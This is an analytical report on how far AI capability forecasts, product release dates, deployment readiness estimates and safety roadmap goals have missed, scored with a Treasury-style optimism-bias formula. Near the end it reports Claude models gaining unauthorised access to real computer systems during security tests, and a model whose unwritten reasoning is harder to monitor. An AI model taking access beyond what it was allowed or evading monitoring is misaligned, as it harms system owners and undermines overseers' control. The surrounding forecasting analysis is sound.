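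Most research on why projects overrun cannot separate the causes in this way. Of the 108 studies that Andalib and Mills reviewed, 66 relied on people's opinions, mainly by asking them to rate or rank possible causes. Respondents who blame their own failures on circumstances will probably rank changes of scope above optimism, and few will volunteer that they misled an approver.

Eliasson thinks the cause matters less than this debate implies, because the remedy is always to reconsider a project when its costs rise and cancel it if necessary. Doing so would limit the damage from all three causes, but only if the approver is willing to cancel. When Sweden revises its plan every four years, it usually removes only a few projects and often none. The cause matters more to an approver who relies on an uplift instead, because a dishonest team may lower its base estimate to make room for the correction.

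## Which way AI capability forecasts and delivery schedules have missed

An uplift helps only if estimates usually miss in the same direction. Since 2022, AI capabilities have improved faster than in most organised forecasts but more slowly than in many of the best-known individual predictions. Developers seem to miss their release dates more often than they beat them, but estimating the average delay reliably would require a much better record than a list of well-known announcements.

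### Scoring a forecast of a date

The Treasury's formula can be applied to a capability forecast if the duration is measured from the day of the forecast to the day an AI system can do the task. A negative bias then means the capability came sooner than forecast. Simon and Newell's ten-year chess prediction came true 29 years late, a bias of 290%.

A more recent forecast missed in the opposite direction. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Measured to that date, the researchers had predicted a wait of about 30 years and the solution took less than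 two, a bias of −94%.

The average of these two biases is 98%, which would mean doubling every forecast. But the mathematics forecast was too long by a factor of 17, while the chess forecast was too short by a factor of only 3.9. Averaging the two ratios of actual to forecast time geometrically (multiplying them and taking the square root) gives 0.48, which would mean halving every forecast. The percentage formula gives more weight to late results because a project can be late by any amount but at most 100% early. This matters little for hospitals, which never open that far ahead of schedule, but it can reverse the correction for AI.

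The date of scoring also affects which errors we can detect. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2054 can be proved too slow in 2026, but it can't be proved too fast until after 2054. Long-range forecasts scored today will therefore include a disproportionate number that were too slow. Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem if someone scores them all after the deadline.

### Forecasts with a fixed deadline

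The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

Four of those questions concerned AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

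| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely outcome would prove little about the forecasts, but all four happened. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. They were not independent, because better language models raised every score, so it is safer to treat the four results as one large miss.

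The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group expected. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI, and an uplift based on their record with one technology would have adjusted forecasts for the other in the wrong direction.

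A different group did much better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast several measures for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Result relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
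| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | −8% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | +32% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | +21% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +2% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +90% |
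| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | −69% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The one benchmark forecast that was too high, 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, is less informative than it looks, because the actual score could not have exceeded it by much. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested on that benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

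Revenue was the largest underestimate. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, starting from a figure that was several months old. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Most of these forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They probably expected faster progress than a typical researcher would have, and that made their benchmark forecasts more accurate, though still slightly too low overall. The direction and size of the error therefore depend on which people the organisers ask.

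### Forecasts that events overtook

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low within months.

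Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. The test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The panel underestimated progress, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much.

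Another question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026. These were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The highest published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

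Part of that error came from underestimating what AI could already do. Anthropic had the model when the panel began answering, but the published record did not yet include it. A forecaster who starts from an old score will predict too low a figure even if they extrapolate the trend perfectly.

Todd was also on the panel and expected faster progress than most panelists, but still underestimated some results. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd partly blames uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, and many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

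Scoring a panel's forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how often the panel underestimated progress. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast that is already too low will stay too low, but a forecast above the current best can't be judged too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could still be too high.

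Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows the same difficulty on a small scale. In January 2026 its author listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder tasks with a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

At a steady rate, AI would have reached about three of the milestones by mid-August. The author judged that it had clearly reached two, by solving the hardest problem of the year's mathematical olympiad and playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old. It had probably reached two more, by making a simple visual novel and finding new mathematics of the kind that top journals publish, though perhaps without explaining it well enough for publication. Reaching four instead of three is broadly consistent with the author's impression that milestones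 were arriving 30–50% faster than expected.

AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, roughly on track in video, and still far from being able to organise a wedding. The author had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A record of well-specified questions may therefore make forecasts look too slow even if forecasts for messier work are about right.

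### Surveys of researchers

Revisions to a forecast can reveal bias before anyone knows the outcome. If forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. A series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were wrong in a predictable way.

The main surveys of AI researchers show forecasts moving earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the first, a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, of whom 352 (21%) replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when the same respondents were contacted again in 2019, they expected many milestones sooner. For example, the year by which AI would have an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved 25 years earlier, from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey.

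AI Impacts, which runs a series of such surveys, received 2,778 replies in 2023. The expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades in 14 months. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, so new respondents could explain some of the change. They are less likely to explain the 2019 revision, because that survey polled earlier respondents again.

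The range of one to five decades comes from asking researchers two similar questions, one about when machines will outperform people at every task and the other about when labour will be fully automated. Their answers differed widely, although it would be hard to build such machines without making full automation possible. An uplift needs a stable size as well as a stable direction, and here the size changes by decades depending on how the question is worded.

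In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents gave 20 of 32 specific milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years. Those ten years have now passed. Checking all 32 would be a fairer test than picking out the surprises, because the researchers chose the list before anyone knew the answers.

### Predictions that came too soon

Well-known predictions by individuals give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other two misses were predictions about AI writing 90% of code and AI agents joining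 the workforce. The only hit was a gold medal at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, the outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

One in five is a poor record, but predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme. Suppose 100 people forecast when AI will first do something, and it happens in 2030. Half predicted an earlier year and half a later one. If journalists quote only the five earliest dates, every quoted prediction will be too early, although the group was right on average. The same selection effect makes the cheapest-looking projects overrun.

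People are also more likely to remember striking successes. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could later have mistaken it for a rough but reasonable history, and that OpenAI hired him about a year after it appeared. The scenario deserves credit as a forecast, but if hundreds of people publish scenarios, a few will probably turn out well, and people will remember those. Remembered forecasts, whether hits or misses, therefore can't show what the average forecaster got wrong.

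Complete forecasting records show less dramatic misses. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as forecast, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

Company leaders' forecasts may still be too early on average. Todd judges that they have been only slightly too optimistic in the past 18 months, and that reading "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. In the Treasury's terms, that is an uplift of 0% to 200%. But Todd derived this rule from the same predictions it describes, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

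### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered this the most likely single course of events, but the most likely date is often earlier than the median date.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in the first year. If that pace continued, the rapid progress the scenario placed in 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. This calculation closely resembles the Treasury's method, because dividing every remaining duration by 0.65 is the same as adding a 54% uplift.

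The correction soon looked too large. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% to about 75% in July 2026, which would reduce the uplift to 33%. Todd checked one of the scenario's revenue predictions, that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and found that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The group's own forecasts moved in both directions over the same period. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. (The group defines an automated coder as AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) Three months later, his median was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it slightly earlier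 again.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

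The size of this surprise depends on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. We also don't yet know when automated researchers will arrive, so the November forecast could still be too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other people who shortened their timelines after the METR report, as well as many sceptics. Those who shortened their timelines were responding to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

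Capability forecasts have therefore missed in both directions. Panels and surveys since 2016 have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics and coding, so lengthening their timelines would have made them less accurate. Shortening timelines would have worsened the forecasts of some company leaders, who expected progress too soon. A forecaster could correct each group's forecasts differently, but the AI Futures Project's experience suggests that even one group's error can change direction within a year.

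### Release dates

Delivery schedules are easier to score. The following statements include some hits as well as the more familiar misses.

| Statement | Made | Outcome | Was "done" clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Musk's AI company, will release Grok 3 by the end of 2024 | July 2024 | February 2025, seven weeks late | Yes |
| OpenAI will start a limited test of its voice mode in late June 2024 | Spring 2024 | End of July 2024, a month late | Yes |
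| OpenAI will release o3-mini around the end of January 2025 | December 2024 | 31 January 2025, on time | Yes |
| AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | January 2025 | Missed, according to the AI Forecast Ledger | No |
| OpenAI will release GPT-5 within "months" | February 2025 | August 2025 | The product, but not the date |
| AI will write 90% of code in three to six months (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | No |
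| xAI will release Grok 4 just after 4 July 2025 | June 2025 | 9 July 2025, on time | Yes |
| xAI will release Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | August 2025 | Still not out in early November 2026 | Yes |
| The AI Futures Project will update its forecasts every quarter | April 2026 | Second-quarter update on 16 August, about seven weeks late | Yes |

Six of the nine statements name both a clear product and a usable date. Two of those were on time, four were late and none was early. The two on-time statements were made about six weeks and less than two weeks before release, when the work was probably almost finished. Musk set dates for Grok 3 and Grok 5 about five or six months ahead and missed them by about 26% and more than 200%. Lead time probably matters here in the same way that business case stages matter for a public project.

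How accurate Amodei's prediction was depends on whose code he meant. Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, the prediction came true within 18 months instead of six, a bias of at most 200%, since the company could have passed 90% before September. Anthropic's figure does not show whether the prediction came true if he meant all the code that anyone writes.

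OpenAI created a similar problem in October 2025, when it set a goal of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026. Human interns range from students who need constant help to people who produce publishable results, so two people could disagree about whether the same system met the goal. A better target would have specified a set of research tasks, the amount of human help allowed and the success rate required.

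Data centres are physical projects, so they resemble the Treasury's cases more closely, but their dates can be just as unclear. A company might count a site as open when the first building has power or when the whole site reaches its planned capacity, which can be years later. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking about total installed capacity in data centres of at least 100 megawatts. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Comparing that forecast with actual capacity will show how accurate it was, but not whether any one developer kept to its schedule.

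Whether a release counts as late can also depend on which forecast it is measured against. In June 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would release a model with downloadable weights later that summer. In July he said the company had planned the release for the following week but needed more time for safety tests. The model came out on 5 August, on time by the June statement and about three weeks late by the July plan.

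### What a fair sample needs

The table is also a biased sample. Its statements come from prominent companies, and people remember them because the product was important or the delay was embarrassing. The table probably omits routine releases that arrived on time. It probably also omits products that companies stopped mentioning, and including those would make the record look worse.

A fair sample would start with a rule for what to include, such as every dated product statement in the official posts of five developers over two years. Researchers should record each statement before its deadline, with the exact words and a test for completion. If the developer later changes the date, the original should stay in the record. Cancelled products should have their own category, and a product with four successive dates should count once, because a single troubled project could otherwise dominate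 the average.

The sample would also have to be fairly large. If overruns have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, estimating the average to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes:

(1.96 × 50 ÷ 10)² = 96 releases

One developer might need years to make that many comparable releases. Its internal plans would provide more data, because they include dates it never announced. The developer may also have missed those dates by more than its public ones, since a cautious company can wait until a product is almost ready before announcing a date.

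For now, we can reasonably expect delivery schedules to run late more often than early. A developer that finishes early can use the spare weeks for more testing or wait for the planned launch, but one with an unfinished product usually has to delay it. In Oxford Global Projects' data on international IT projects, the typical project finished on time but a minority ran very late. The same may be true of AI products. If so, an average uplift would push back the planned dates of many releases that would have been on time, and would still be far too small for one like Grok 5.

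## How far estimates of readiness have missed

Readiness is a judgement that a system is good enough for a stated purpose, so an estimate of it can be wrong about the date, the standard or both. A developer can release a product on time even if it works badly for its users or its safeguards are too weak. Organisations have usually taken much longer than planned to put AI into service, but the technology has sometimes improved so fast that a verdict of "not ready" was out of date within a year. The record for safety work is very short and comes mostly from developers.

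### What would count as an outturn

For deployment readiness, the outturn is when the intended users start relying on the system in their ordinary work and how much it then helps them. Suppose a bank expects a system to answer 60% of customer queries correctly by June, but it answers 45% in June and reaches 60% in December. The bank should record a 25% shortfall in benefits in June and a delay of six months. Recording only that the system went live in June would hide both errors.

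Estimates that were too pessimistic are harder to find. If the bank decides the system isn't ready and never uses it, nobody learns whether it would have worked. The same is true of a road that an approver rejects.

An incident can prove that a safeguard was inadequate, but a lack of incidents is much weaker evidence that it is adequate. A safeguard that fails in 3% of tests still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). A clean run of 100 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. A rate just below that would still be far too high if one failure could be catastrophic. Real attackers may also try methods the testers did not think of.

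### Chest scans in the NHS

In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put AI tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, and each network chose a tool for its members. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the networks, three of them in depth. The table shows the programme's delays, counted from its launch.

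| Milestone | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed, first network | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| Contract signed, second network | 4 | 10 | 150% |
| Contract signed, third network | 4 | 14 | 250% |
| First clinical use at any site | 5 | 10 | 100% |

The plan allowed one month between contract and first use. In the three networks, it took six, two and four months. By June 2025, 23 months after the launch, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. The formula cannot yet be applied to the other 23 trusts.

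A standard uplift would have made the estimate more accurate, but still too low. Adding the 83% average schedule overrun of British IT projects to the planned five months gives about nine months, close to the ten that the first site took. But the three networks studied in depth took 12, 14 and 18 months to reach their first clinical use.

Almost all of the delay came from buying and installing the AI tools for reading scans, and a more accurate model would have shortened hardly any of this work. Every supplier had already passed a national approval process, but the networks still had to assemble panels of specialists, compare up to nine bids each, and answer losing suppliers, some of whom brought legal challenges. In some networks, each trust signed its own contract. The trusts then had to connect the tools to local imaging systems while their staff were busy with patients.

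NHS England wanted the programme to reduce backlogs and ease the pressure on staff, but staff still had to assess every scan themselves before looking at the AI's result. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the protocol for a second evaluation, sets out how researchers will study the tools' effects and costs in use. Only results of that kind can show whether the programme delivered the intended benefits.

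### Driverless cars

In 2019, Musk predicted a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020, at most 20 months away. If the small service that began in Texas in June 2025 counts as delivery, it took 74 months, an optimism bias of 270%. That figure understates the miss, because each car carried an employee and the service had far fewer than a million cars.

General Motors announced in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about 55 months after the announcement. A launch by the end of 2019 would have taken at most 25 months, so the optimism bias was at least 120%. The service never reached the planned scale, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

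Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, met its launch date by relaxing the standard. It had planned to open a commercial service in 2018 and did so in Phoenix that December, but with a trained driver behind the wheel. The more important step, offering driverless rides to the general public there, came 22 months later, in October 2020. A list of launch dates would show no delay. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without drivers in several American cities, so anyone who concluded from the early failures that the technology would never work was also wrong.

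Like other famous predictions, these show how large a miss can be, but not how large it usually is.

### Programmers who expected to work faster

A randomised trial provides better evidence, because the researchers recorded the forecasts before anyone started work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI.

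The programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI was therefore forecast to take 76 minutes and took 119, a bias of 57%. Outside experts were further off. Machine learning specialists forecast a 38% reduction and economists 39%, for biases of 92% and 95%. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been from 2% to 39%, which would put the programmers' bias between 34% and 83%.

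When the study ended, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. If their employer had asked them whether the tool was ready, their answers would have matched the forecast almost exactly. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they had mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

Becker and colleagues found several features of the work that probably contributed to the slowdown. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were large and had strict standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. The people running the project would send such work back, even though it would pass an automatic test of the core function.

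The result also went out of date quickly. METR, which had run the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for the new recruits was 4%.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. Other programmers declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

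Even so, the second trial shows how correcting a forecast with old errors can make it worse. Suppose the returning programmers had again forecast 76 minutes for a 100-minute task, and an approver had added the 57% from the first trial. The corrected forecast would have been 119 minutes, but the second trial's estimate implies the task would have taken 82. The correction would have turned a forecast that was 7% too low into one that was 45% too high.

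Self-reports are not enough to establish how much further AI has improved since then. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gave reasons to doubt that the reported gains were so large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

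### Verdicts that expire

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Whether 41.3% is good enough depends on what happens to the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and it costs another $50 to check the result reliably. A client who tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails pays, on average:

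$20 + $50 + (1 − success rate) × $500

At a 2.5% success rate, the cost is $558, so using AI wastes money. At 41.3%, it is $364, a saving of more than a quarter. The break-even point is 14%, which the best agents passed at some time during those 13 months. But an agent that fails on most projects is still not ready for a client who cannot check its work.

One NHS network needed 14 months just to sign a contract. An organisation that slow could reject a tool because of a test result that no longer applies to any product on the market. It could also make the opposite mistake and assume that better models will let it finish sooner, when most of the delay is in contracts and training. A single percentage for deployment readiness would mix the two errors. It makes more sense to lengthen the estimate for the organisation's own work and retest the AI shortly before deciding.

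### OpenAI's four-year goal

Long-range safety research has the opposite problem, because it may never reach a point where anyone can score it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with a four-year goal for controlling superintelligent AI, and defined success partly as producing evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Most safety goals have a less definite test of success, but this one is still hard to score because the community has thousands of members and no agreed way to decide whether they are convinced.

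OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its 48-month schedule. Lengthening the schedule by the Treasury's 54% adjustment for development projects would have moved the deadline from July 2027 to the second half of 2029, but it would not have addressed the loss of the team.

OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that. One of them said nobody had told the team whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of it at the end. With equal amounts, the team would have been due about 4% of the secured computing power by the time it closed, so a shortfall against the full 20% is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

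The stronger evidence is that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, according to Kahn's sources. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike publicly and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

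If OpenAI had promised the computing power on a yearly schedule, with 5% in the first year for example, the team could have reported a shortfall after a few months, while there was still time to correct it.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI model so that people can detect problems that don't show in its answers. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the field a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

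The deadline has not passed, but the work is behind schedule. In December 2026 Anthropic's team considered its tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

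These changes may well be sensible, but they make the original estimates impossible to score. The goal is also hard to test, because measuring the share of a model's problems that a tool detects requires knowing how many problems there are. Researchers can instead train a model to have known faults and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 16 of 20, it has detected 80% of them, though it may do worse on faults that nobody planted.

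The standard also rises as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading what it writes. A monitoring method that is adequate for one model could therefore be inadequate for the next, a problem road designers do not have because the terrain stays the same while they plan.

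### Safety goals with dates

Shorter-term, more specific goals give a clearer record. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the ones it has since finished, changed or dropped. The table shows the time between the day Anthropic set each of these goals and its first target date.

| Goal | Set | First target | Finished | Bias |
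|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on policies for keeping customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | 29 March | −7% |
| Choose and start experimental security projects | 19 February | 1 April | By 2 April | 2% |
| Policy proposals for governments | 19 February | 1 July | By 8 July | 5% |
| Find weaknesses in its own safeguards as well as outsiders do | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | 6 October | −28% |
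| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May | 30 September | 321% |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | 30 September | 0% |
| Checks on Claude's training and behaviour | 19 February | 1 October | Retired 19 October | None |

The six finished goals have a mean bias of 49% and a median of 1%. The whole difference comes from one goal, the first phase of the secure research environment, which Anthropic moved in May from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for a broader security programme. Measured against the new date, that goal was on time, and the mean bias for all six falls to −5%. Anyone using this record to calculate an uplift would first have to decide whether a change of priorities counts as a forecasting error.

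The retired goal is the most important one for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of achieving most of the goal, and it did much of the work. But it tested its arguments about the model's behaviour less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running one check of its training data, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and is still considering which alignment goals to set instead.

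Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met a goal. It did set a clear test for its search for weaknesses, requiring an internal method to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. But those comparisons covered only safeguards against biological weapons, while the goal also included chemical ones. As Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these are "public goals", not commitments, so missing one has no automatic consequences.

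xAI made a smaller promise and missed it by more than most of these. It published a draft of its safety policy in February 2025 and planned to release an updated version within three months. The new version came out in August, after more than six months, a bias of about 115%.

A developer can also meet a safety goal on schedule but after the AI systems that require it have arrived. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have reached most of its safety goals by then, but its broadest security goal is due on 1 July 2027. If such systems arrived in February, Anthropic could meet that deadline five months after their arrival. Recent surveys have predicted slower progress in AI capability than occurred more often than they have predicted faster progress, which makes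 a gap of this kind more likely.

Finishing the planned work also does not prove that it is adequate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the tests, and an error in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. This failure would not have counted as a missed deadline for any of the seven goals in the table.

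Most safety judgments never get such a clear result. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. No catastrophe has happened since then, but that does not show which of them was right.

### Testing against a release date

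If safety work falls behind but the release date stays fixed, the developer has to shorten testing. Suppose it plans eight weeks of tests, but the model is ready for testing six weeks late. Keeping the release date leaves two weeks for tests, a 75% cut that doesn't appear as an overrun in the schedule.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods.

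Shorter tests are not necessarily worse. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses took one to two days to match what outsiders had found in weeks or months. To tell whether a developer has saved time or skipped work, outsiders would need the original test plan and a list of the tests completed, with the number of attempts at each.

Developers have also delayed releases for safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The planned delay is six weeks, but Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

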